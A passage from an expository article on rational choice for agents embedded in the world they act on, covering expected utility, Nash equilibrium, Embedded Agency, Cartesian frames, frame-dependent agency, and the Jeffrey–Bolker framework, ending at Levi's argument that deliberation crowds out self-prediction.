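# Rational choice for agents that are part of the world they act on

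## What the standard theory of rational choice assumes

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it should choose. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Game theory extends the study to several agents whose choices affect one another. Both took their modern shape in the mid-twentieth century, with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In both theories, an agent faces a problem whose rules are already settled and picks an act, and the rules determine the result from that act and the circumstances. This account is harder to apply when the agent is part of those circumstances.

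### Acts, states and outcomes

The standard analysis breaks a choice into three ingredients. Acts are the things the agent can do. States are features of the world that the agent does not control and may be unsure about. Outcomes, which Savage called consequences, are what the agent ultimately cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a simple example, in which someone planning a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella:

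| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how strongly the walker prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of its utilities across the states *s*, each weighted by the probability of that state:

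$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

This requires more than a ranking of the outcomes. Changing the utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8 preserves the order of preference, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured strength of preference with lotteries. If the walker is indifferent between being dry but encumbered for certain and an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then "dry but encumbered" has a utility of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, a single probability function and a utility function (fixed except for its zero point and unit) represent the agent as maximising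 expected utility.

Savage's result depends on his definition of an act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives as a function from states to outcomes. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, is the rule "wet if it rains, dry and free if it does not". The walker may have no idea whether it will rain, but she must therefore know what happens to her if it rains and she has no umbrella. In the table, she can be uncertain about which column is the actual state, but not about the outcome in each cell. Because some states leave a result to chance, later theorists allowed a cell to hold probabilities over outcomes, without changing the table's structure.

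The formula also requires that the states not depend on the act, since it weights each state by P(s), which does not involve *a*. Suppose someone who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to quit, and draws up a table whose columns are "long life" and "short life". Within each column she prefers smoking, so the formula favors smoking whatever probabilities she assigns. This is a bad argument, because smoking makes a short life more likely. The usual repair is to make the columns describe how her body would react to tobacco, which is settled whether she smokes or not. That works, but she must know which features of the world are independent of her choice before she can draw the table. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory drops the requirement by using P(s|a), the probability of the state given the act. This means treating the agent's own acts as events with probabilities, which some philosophers reject.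 The two formulas favor opposite choices in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already set the payoffs based on a forecast of the agent's choice.

The theory also requires that no state rule out any of the acts, because otherwise the table would have impossible cells. A state must therefore leave out the agent's choice, so it cannot be a complete description of the world.

### Games and equilibrium

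In a game, each agent's uncertainty includes what the other agents will do. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each, and for each player a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is a full plan of play, which is just a single move when each player moves once and simultaneously. A mixed strategy assigns a fixed probability to each pure strategy. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, when each player's strategy maximises that player's payoff "if the strategies of the others are held fixed".

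Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. He constructed a rule that takes any combination of strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards any pure strategies that would earn that player more against the others' current strategies. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one combination unchanged, and in that combination no player has a better reply to the others.

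The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story for an audience of psychologists. Two prisoners in separate cells may each confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Silence towards the police is cooperation with the other prisoner, and confession is defection. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first:

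| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The case for defecting takes two lines:

- If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 3 and cooperating pays 2.
- If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the claim that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Their colleagues played it for a hundred rounds and did not settle into steady defection. Nash replied, correctly, that this does not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round, so the single round remains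 the hard case.

Each of the two lines compares cells within one column. To conclude "defect" from them, one must also assume that the other player's choice stays fixed when one's own changes. For each player, the other's choice is the state, so this is the same condition as in the smoker's problem, that states must not depend on acts. Nash stated the condition explicitly in his definition. It is less visible in the usual definition of a best response as the strategy that does best given one's beliefs about the others. *Translucent Players* (2016) points out that this definition assumes those beliefs would not change if the player switched strategies. The assumption is hard to fault for two strangers in separate prison cells, but it is much less obvious for old partners who know how each other think, or for two copies of one computer program.

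### The agent outside the world and the agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace such assumptions to a general picture of agents, which they explain with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. To choose well, he has to find the input that gives the highest score.

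Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "decoupled" for much the same idea and counts classical game theory among the theories built on it. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

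Emmy, the other character, lives in the world she is trying to affect. There is no function for her to feed inputs into. There is an environment, she is in it, and which action she takes is one more fact about it. She will take only one action in the end, so it is unclear what makes that action better than the ones she does not take. Emmy is an embedded agent, and Demski and Garrabrant give four properties of such agents:

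- They have no well-defined input and output channels. Nothing marks the exact place where Emmy stops and her surroundings begin.
- They are smaller than their environment, so they cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of all of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts similar to those of the environment, and can be taken apart, copied or damaged like anything else.

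The properties are connected. For example, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it. If a copy elsewhere does whatever Emmy does, her hands are no longer clearly her only output.

Being part of the world matters for the theory of choice only when something the dualistic picture leaves out affects the result. Everyone who has ever carried an umbrella was an embedded agent, and the table still worked for them. The walker does not affect whether it rains, so she loses nothing by leaving herself out of the model.

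### When outcomes are not fixed in advance

That can happen in at least three ways, each of which causes a problem in a different part of the decision table.

*Others respond to what the agent is like.* In this case, which column is actual depends on which row the agent chooses. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, imagine two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Each must first discuss the matter with its board, and the discussion may leak. A firm that expects its rival to retaliate after a leak may decide that suing is no longer worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose the other player intends to cooperate but will defect if it learns that you are going to, and that it learns this with probability ε. Defecting then yields 3(1 − ε) + 1ε = 3 − 2ε on average, which is less than the 2 from cooperating when ε exceeds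 one half, even though the payoffs in the table are unchanged. Halpern and Pass call players opaque when one player's change of strategy does not affect the others' strategies, and they consider this unrealistic in many situations.

A leak is an ordinary chain of cause and effect, but choices can also be linked without one influencing the other. Meulemans and colleagues consider identical copies of one artificial agent playing the dilemma against each other. The copies' choices will match, although neither affects the other. Whether a rational agent should take account of a match it does not cause is among the oldest disputes in the field.

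*The agent's own expectations or policy change what it faces.* The columns may stay the same while the contents of the cells change. Suppose each player in the dilemma feels guilt that lowers its payoff by 2 whenever it defects against someone it believes was counting on its cooperation. If both players expect cooperation, defecting yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, so they cooperate. If both expect defection, they feel no guilt, the original payoffs apply, and they defect. The players and their available moves are the same in both cases, but their expectations change the payoffs. Game theorists call games with belief-dependent payoffs psychological games.

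The natural defence of the standard theory is to describe outcomes more finely, so that "3 with a clear conscience" and "3 after a betrayal" become different outcomes. But a player then needs to know its own expectations, including what it expects to choose, before it can fill in the payoff table. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues that the usual test for an equilibrium, in which one player deviates alone, does not fit payoffs defined by beliefs. He doubts that game theory in its current form can capture all strategic interaction, even in principle.

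A policy, meaning a rule for what to do after every possible history, can have the same kind of effect. A blackmailer who knows his victims well writes only to those who would pay. Someone with a firm policy of refusing gets no letter, and so benefits from a refusal that never takes place. (This is also a case of others responding to what the agent is like, so the categories overlap.)

*The agent cannot list the possible outcomes.* The table is then missing columns. In ordinary uncertainty, the walker does not know whether it will rain, but "rain" is on her list. Bayesian reasoning, the standard method of learning from evidence, starts with a set of possible worlds and rules out or lowers the probability of those that fit the agent's observations badly. It works as intended if the true world is in the set. But a world with only 300 yes-or-no features has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more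 than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Compression helps, but Emmy's world also contains Emmy and the compressed model she stores. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she may be unable to store even one correct and detailed hypothesis about how her world works.

A theory of rational choice for agents of this kind must answer three questions. The first is how to model the agent and its world as one system, given that the table describes the world without the agent's choice. Sjölander (2026) writes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that the field still lacks a unified modelling language, and that authors often leave unclear which parts of their models are the agent's beliefs and which are facts.

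It is also unclear what "the best choice" means inside such a model, since the agent will not take the alternatives, and if it had taken one, other things might have been different too. Decades of argument over highly accurate predictors have produced no consensus. Sjölander suspects this is partly because authors call one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

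Meulemans and colleagues have recently tried to cover all of this with one theory. They model agents that hold beliefs about whole universes containing the agents themselves, and they replace Nash equilibrium with new equilibrium concepts that allow for similarity between players. Their convergence results assume that the true universe is among those the agent considers possible. They construct a class of hypotheses for which this holds, but only for idealised agents. The assumption may not hold for an agent much smaller than its world.

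## Describing the agent and the world as one system

### From a loop to a universe

The usual way to join an agent to its surroundings is a loop. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent acts again. Write *h* for the history so far, *a* for an action and *e* for what the agent observes next, including any reward. A policy π supplies the probability π(a | h) of each action after each history, and an environment ν supplies the probability ν(e | h, a) of each observation. Multiplying them round by round gives the probability of any history of *t* rounds:

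$$P(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k)$$

Here *h*ₖ₋₁ is the history before round *k*. Both factors can depend on all of it, so the model covers environments that change over time, including ones that contain other learners. Meulemans and colleagues construct one player's environment in a game by combining the rules with every policy except that player's own, then averaging over whatever the player cannot see.

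A universe replaces the separate agent and environment functions with one distribution λ over whole histories. The conditional probability λ(a | h) gives the agent part, and λ(e | h, a) gives the environment part. Any distribution over histories splits this way, so for predicting what will happen, a universe is equivalent to a loop between agent and environment. They differ in what the agent can be unsure about. An agent that spreads its belief over several universes revises their weights after each of its own actions as well as after each observation, because some universes made that action more likely than others did. Its beliefs about itself and its surroundings are therefore coupled, since its own actions are evidence about its surroundings.

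Take a single round with a slot machine that has two levers, and suppose this table is the universe:

| | Win | Lose |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each row sums to 0.5, so the policy is (0.5, 0.5). The chance of winning is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after left and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 after right. (For a lever the player pulls with probability zero, the division would be undefined.) It looks as if the player should pull left.

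But at least two different machines produce this table. One has working levers. The left lever pays out 80% of the time and the right lever 20%, and the player chooses between them by tossing a coin. The other has dummy levers, which do nothing. Each morning a technician tosses a coin. On heads, he sets the machine to pay out 80% of the time and puts up a sign that always gets the player to pull left. On tails, he sets it to 20% and puts up a sign that always gets her to pull right. In both machines, the probability of (left, win) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other three cells match as well.

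Suppose a friend grabs the player's hand and pulls left whatever the sign says. She wins with probability 0.8 if the levers work, and with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 if they are dummies. We therefore cannot tell from the table whether the player has any control over winning, and watching her play for another thousand mornings would not help.

Meulemans and colleagues meet this problem when they define a best response, because their agent must extract an environment from its universe before it can optimise. The agent can condition on its action, as in the calculation that gave 0.8, or treat the action as an intervention in Judea Pearl's causal sense, which here means revising the weights on universes after observations but not after actions. A player who gives equal weight to a "heads" universe and a "tails" universe gets 0.8 for the left lever by conditioning and 0.5 by intervening.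 Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning because it allows new ways to cooperate, and because current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support interventions. Neither reason establishes that 0.8 is the right number for someone facing dummy levers.

Defining a universe also requires deciding in advance which events belong to the agent, because its histories consist of one particular agent's actions and observations.

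### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devised Cartesian frames to make that decision explicit. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set *W* of possible worlds. A frame over *W* has three components: a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of ways the environment could be, and a function that takes each pair (a, e) to a world a·e in *W*. A finite frame is a matrix, much like a decision table, but with whole worlds in its cells and no utilities or probabilities anywhere. Here is the umbrella problem as a frame:

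| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The framework has no built-in inputs or outputs, so Garrabrant (2020) derives them from the matrix in a talk also called *Cartesian Frames*. Let *S* be any set of worlds, such as the worlds in which it rains.

- The agent can **ensure** *S* if some row lies entirely inside *S*. In symbols, there is an *a* such that a·e ∈ S for every *e*.
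- It can **prevent** *S* if some row lies entirely outside *S*.
- It can **control** *S* if it can both ensure it and prevent it.
- It can **observe** *S* if it can make its choice depend on *S*. That is, for any two rows there must be a row that matches one of them wherever it yields a world in *S*, and matches the other wherever it yields a world outside *S*.

In the frame above, the walker controls whether she has an umbrella. She cannot observe rain, because that would require a row for "umbrella in rain, none in sun", which the frame lacks. If she has a window, the frame gains two rows, "umbrella exactly when it rains" and "umbrella exactly when it is sunny". She can now observe rain, and she also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather. Neither the old pair of rows nor the new pair is more basic in the frame. One can describe the new rows as complicated policies built from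 the old ones, or equally treat "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather" as the simple options and "always carry it" as the compound one.

Garrabrant then adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the walker is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so no set of worlds contains all of one row and none of another, and the walker controls nothing. She can still ensure that either she has an umbrella or the meteor strikes. Her loss of control is awkward for anyone who wants control to capture what agents ordinarily do, since most real agents might never have existed. Garrabrant addresses this with an operation that deletes columns, so that we can say the walker controls whether she has an umbrella, assuming there is no meteor.

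An agent cannot both control and observe the same thing if the environment has at least one column. Suppose *S* is observable, and some column contains a world outside *S* in row *x* and a world inside *S* in row *y*. Observability requires a row *z* that copies *x* when *z*'s result is in *S* and copies *y* when it is not. In this column, if *z*'s result is in *S*, *z* copies *x*, whose result is outside *S*. If *z*'s result is outside *S*, *z* copies *y*, whose result is inside. Both cases are contradictions, so every column must lie wholly inside or wholly outside *S*. But if the agent could also control *S*, one row would lie wholly inside *S* and another wholly outside, so every column would contain both kinds of world. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this, because whatever an agent can observe has to be settled "before" whatever it controls.

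A single set of worlds admits many frames. All of these are frames on the same four umbrella worlds:

| Agent | Rows | Columns | Controls | Observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker without a window | 2 | 2 | the umbrella | nothing |
| Walker with a window | 4 | 2 | the umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | rain |
| Powerless bystander | 1 | 4 | nothing | everything |
| Walker and weather as one agent | 4 | 1 | everything | nothing |

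("Everything" and "nothing" here exclude the empty set and the set of all worlds.) The last two rows show how technical the word "observe" has become. A bystander with only one option observes everything because it has no choice that could fail to depend on the facts. Garrabrant concedes in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) that this is counterintuitive.

Frames for the same situation can differ in what they count as the agent. Let two teammates choose *x* and *y*, let *z* stand for everything else, and let f(x, y, z) be the resulting world. If the team is the agent, the rows are pairs (x, y) and the columns are values of *z*. If only the first teammate is the agent, the rows are values of *x* and the columns are pairs (y, z). The function *f* is the same in both frames. Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from the team to the teammate externalizing, since it moves part of the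 agent into the environment, and the reverse step internalizing. Emmy and a copy of her can be treated in the same two ways. A frame that counts both as the agent has a row in which both cooperate, while a frame that counts only Emmy leaves the copy's choice to the environment. Demski and Garrabrant observe that what she controls depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself", and the mathematics of frames does not determine where that boundary goes.

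Frames do distinguish the two slot machines. With dummy levers, both rows of each column give the same result, either a payout or none. With working levers, there are columns in which left pays and right does not. A frame can represent this difference because every cell describes what would happen if its row and column were combined, even if that never happens. But someone must already know this information to build the frame. A frame also treats every option as open in every column, so it leaves out the influence of the technician's sign on the player. Without probabilities, a frame does not determine which lever to pull, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work.

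### Whether there is an agent at all

So far the agent's existence has not been in doubt, only its extent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent at all also depends on a choice of description. They call this choice a reference frame, which is a broader and looser notion than a Cartesian frame. They begin with a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal. Each condition, they argue, needs a prior commitment from the observer:

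- *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that one can count a stick as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program, one can put the random number generator on either side, and the optimal policy may change with the choice.
- *Source of action.* There are methods for finding the agents in a causal model, but their verdict depends on which variables the model contains.
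- *Goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if it wanted 20°. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour whatever.
- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a formal definition of a reference frame nor a proof. Their cases about boundaries and goals are stronger because they rest on mathematical results, whereas the one about adaptation looks like a disagreement over the meaning of a word. They also call the observer's commitments arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency is relative to them. A car's speed, for example, is relative to a reference frame, but measuring it against the road to enforce a speed limit is not an arbitrary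 choice.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), consider a physical system whose internal state changes as inputs arrive. An observer chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state *m* a probability distribution ψ(m) over some hidden feature of the world. The map is consistent if the belief it assigns to the next state is always the one that Bayes' theorem requires, given the previous belief and the input. Whether a given map is consistent is a mathematical fact, but several maps may be consistent for the same system, and the system's dynamics do not determine which is correct. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which uses sets of possible states instead of probabilities, also concludes that the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself".

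Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state that actions influence, signals that reveal the state only in part, and a reward for each combination of state and action. Their physical system produces an output ω(m) in each internal state *m*. An observer can consistently read it as solving the POMDP if the attributed beliefs update correctly and the output is always the optimal action π* for the attributed belief:

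$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Biehl and Virgo propose to call the system and the POMDP together an agent. Their example is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and a fixed formula changes the number after each input. Starting from 0.5, an input of type 2 changes the number to 0.12, and a second changes it to about 0.105, which switches the output from action 2 to action 1. These rules fully describe the mechanism, but the number can also be read as the probability that a certain hidden state obtains in a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Under that reading, each change is the correct Bayesian update, and each output is the action Sondik proved optimal.

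The interpretation depends only on the machine's internals, so the hidden state need not exist and the beliefs can be consistent but false. The machine never receives the rewards. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes anything that only approximates it, presumably including people.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes an agent only by its behaviour. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The paper models behaviour as a transducer, an object that has a probability distribution over outputs and, after each output and input, becomes another transducer. This definition refers to itself and has no starting case. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), makes it rigorous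 using coinduction, a technique for reasoning about structures that unfold without end. An environment is a transducer with the input and output types swapped, so the agent and environment can take each other's outputs as inputs, and the coupled pair requires no outside input.

The observer attributes to the system a belief that it is in a particular environment, along with a success signal that the system never sees. The attribution is permissible if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. Every system has a permissible attribution under this definition, because all policies do equally well in an environment where success never comes. Even a rock behaves optimally there. A stricter test requires the system's policy to be the *only* optimal one for some environment. McGregor and colleagues prove that, if any policy is allowed, exactly the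 deterministic systems pass. A system that randomises cannot be uniquely best, because always taking one of the actions it mixes would do just as well. The stricter test does not separate agents from other things either, since a ticking clock is deterministic.

Still, if an attribution of beliefs is permissible now, an updated version of it is permissible after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that it also assumes the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. This makes sense for a system that needs to succeed only once, because nothing it does after succeeding matters. For systems with limited memory, the updated attribution can fail to be permissible.

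### Whether some descriptions predict better

These results show that an agent-like description is nearly always possible, but not that it is useful, which was Dennett's own criterion. Saying that a chess computer wants to win helps a great deal to predict its moves, while saying that a stone wants to reach the ground does not help to predict the parabola it follows.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One family of descriptions treats it as a device, which reacts to its last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead. The other family treats it as an agent, which wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it. Each family gives some probability to the path that the triangle actually takes. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of that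 probability, so lower is better and a gap of 1 means a factor of about 2.7:

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
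| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.85 favors the agent description by more than 900 to 1, starting from even odds. For the circles, the odds favor the device description by hundreds of millions to one. Both descriptions could be applied in both cases, but one was clearly better in each.

The random walk shows that a description can win this comparison and still predict poorly. The device description comes out ahead by about 12 to 1, but guessing uniformly among the four directions would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either description's score. The triangle that changes its goal is more troubling. Its agent score of 30.30 comes from a model that allows for a change of goal. When Orseau and colleagues used a model with one fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14 and the device description won.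 The result for the same path changed because the observer considered a different set of hypotheses.

One could try to remove the observer's influence by admitting every computable device and penalising each by the length of its program. But one of those devices is a program that interprets agent descriptions, so describing an agent as a device can add at most the length of that interpreter. To allow a larger gap between the two descriptions, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising computing time, but the result then depends on how burdensome computation is for the observer. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this method can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle, since it presupposes well-defined classes of each.

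Orseau and colleagues also take the boundary as given, with the triangle as the system and the grid as its environment, but the same reasoning extends to boundaries. Suppose two machines run independently, and each has two switches whose positions are correlated. If the boundary runs between the machines, a full description of the switch positions takes 3 probabilities per machine, 6 in all. If the boundary instead cuts across both machines, so that each side has one switch from each, the sides are no longer independent and a general description takes 15 probabilities. An observer with limited data will usually predict better with 6 numbers to estimate than with 15. In this sense, some boundaries are better than others regardless of anyone's taste.

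But it does not help with the slot machine. Every record of ordinary play is equally probable whether the levers work or are dummies, so more of this data cannot help the player tell which is true. If she prefers simple explanations, she will probably favor working levers, since they involve no technician, and she will be wrong whenever there is one. To find out what she controls, she needs to make a pull that does not follow the sign or know how the machine works.

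## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own choices

The slot-machine player wants to know what her lever controls. Her own pull is one of the events in her world, so to model that world completely, she needs beliefs about which lever she will pull. Savage's theory does not include such beliefs, and some philosophers argue that nobody should have them while still deciding.

### What Savage's framework leaves out and what it forces in

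Savage assigns probabilities to sets of states. The walker with the umbrella therefore has a probability for "It will rain", which is such a set, but not for "I will take the umbrella", which is an act, a function from states to outcomes. Chai and colleagues (2016) regard this clean separation between chance in nature and the decision maker's will as an advantage over some later models.

Savage's axioms also require the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, whether or not she could perform it. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes (dry but encumbered, wet, dry and free), which makes 3² = 9 functions. The walker can perform only two of them. The other seven include "dry and free if it rains, wet if it does not", which she may well think impossible. If we add nuclear war to the outcomes, she must also rank an act that starts a nuclear war exactly when it rains.

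Savage's framework includes impossible acts because he derives probabilities from preferences. To find out whether the walker thinks rain is more likely than not, he asks whether she would rather get the better outcome if it rains or if it doesn't. "Dry and free if it rains, wet if it does not" has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, while the reverse, leaving the umbrella at home, has 4. Her preference for the first shows that she thinks rain is more likely, but she believes the act she prefers is impossible. Savage himself had doubts about the framework. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, quotes him asking whether it is even possible to insist that acts never influence events.

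### One algebra for acts, states and outcomes

In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a framework without this division. It starts with an algebra of propositions, a collection closed under "not", "and" and "or". The algebra includes "It rains", "I get wet" and "I take the umbrella" on equal terms. A function P assigns each proposition a probability, and a function U assigns it a desirability, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true.

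The central axiom is averaging. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true and the agent prefers *A* to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" must rank between them. In numbers, its desirability is an average weighted by probability:

$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Suppose the walker thinks she will take the umbrella with probability 0.7, and that rain has probability 0.6 whatever she does. Her desirabilities are then:

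| Proposition | Desirability |
|---|---|
| I take the umbrella | 5 |
| I leave it at home | 4 |
| I take it or leave it | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 |
| It rains | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 |
| It does not rain | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 |

How bad the news of rain is depends on what she expects to do. If she were sure to carry the umbrella, rain would make no difference to her. But the desirabilities of the two acts do not depend on the 0.7. They remain 5 and 4 if we change it to 0.1.

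Bolker proved that preferences obeying averaging, a second axiom called impartiality and some continuity conditions can always be represented by such a P and U. Impartiality provides a test for equal probability. The test starts with two incompatible propositions that the agent likes equally and joins each by "or" to a third that she likes more. If the two combinations are equally desirable, the original propositions are equally probable, because a more probable one would have lowered the average more. This test needs no impossible acts. However, unlike Savage's theorem, Bolker's does not generally single out one probability function. It also assumes that every proposition divides into more specific ones without end, which is not true of any finite agent's algebra.

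Some philosophers want decision theory to treat the agent as one more physical system. Herrmann (2023) discusses this project as naturalism in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. Defenders of the Jeffrey–Bolker framework argue that it meets two naturalist demands. *Richness* requires the framework to include every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about her own acts and beliefs. *Austerity* requires it to leave out whatever she is certain cannot happen. Savage's framework fails both. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework meets the first because it treats "I take the umbrella" as an ordinary proposition, and the second because the agent need not evaluate anything she gives probability zero.

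The same defenders grant that the framework does not yet represent how an agent comes to see something as under her control. This matters in the table, where "It does not rain" has the highest desirability but nothing in P or U indicates that the walker cannot choose it.

That information has to come from outside the framework, and so does a rule of choice. The framework represents the agent's beliefs and desires, and the rule selects an act based on them. Jeffrey's own rule was evidential decision theory, under which the agent chooses the available act with the highest desirability. A causal decision theorist can keep the same algebra and probabilities but evaluate the acts by a different calculation, so rejecting Jeffrey's rule is no reason to reject his framework. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi object to the framework itself, because it gives the agent's acts probabilities.

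### The argument that deliberation excludes prediction

Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this claim. The weak thesis is that an agent never gives probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is currently choosing among. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that she gives these options no probabilities at all. On Levi's view, she can still predict choices she will make later, and other people can predict what she is about to do.

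Spohn defends the strong thesis by arguing that an agent's probabilities for her own acts play no part in her decision, because she chooses the act she likes best however probable it is. Her choices could therefore never reveal those probabilities, and he thinks a decision model should contain only beliefs and desires that choices and preferences can reveal.

He also argues from betting:

1. A probability shows itself in the odds at which an agent will bet.
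2. An agent can win a bet on her own act simply by performing it.
3. So whether she accepts the bet depends on how much she would gain, and the odds are irrelevant.
4. So no odds measure a probability for her act, and she has no such probability.

The walker's numbers illustrate the third step. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 to her and leaving it is worth 4. Suppose she is offered a bet that she will leave it, with a price of 4 and a prize of 6, both in units of utility. The bet would add 2 to the value of leaving the umbrella, making it worth 6, so she should accept and leave it. If the price is 1 and the prize is 1.5, leaving it is worth only 4.5, so she should refuse. The odds are the same in both cases because the price is two-thirds of the prize.

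Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues by reduction to absurdity. Suppose the walker does have probabilities for her options.

1. If she uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities, they must equal her fair betting rates. (A fair betting rate is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet.)
2. While she is deciding, someone offers her a bet that she will take the umbrella. She now has four options, since she can combine either act with accepting or refusing.
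3. At any price up to the full prize, accepting the bet and taking the umbrella is at least as good as every other combination. Her fair betting rate is therefore 1.
4. So she is certain that she will take the umbrella.
5. An act that an agent is certain she will not perform is not an option for her.
6. So taking the umbrella is her only option, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

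The same reasoning would apply to every choice, and Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He therefore rejects the initial supposition. He says only that such probabilities are useless to a deliberating agent if she cannot use them to calculate expected utilities, not that she contradicts herself by having them.

### Which premises the critics reject

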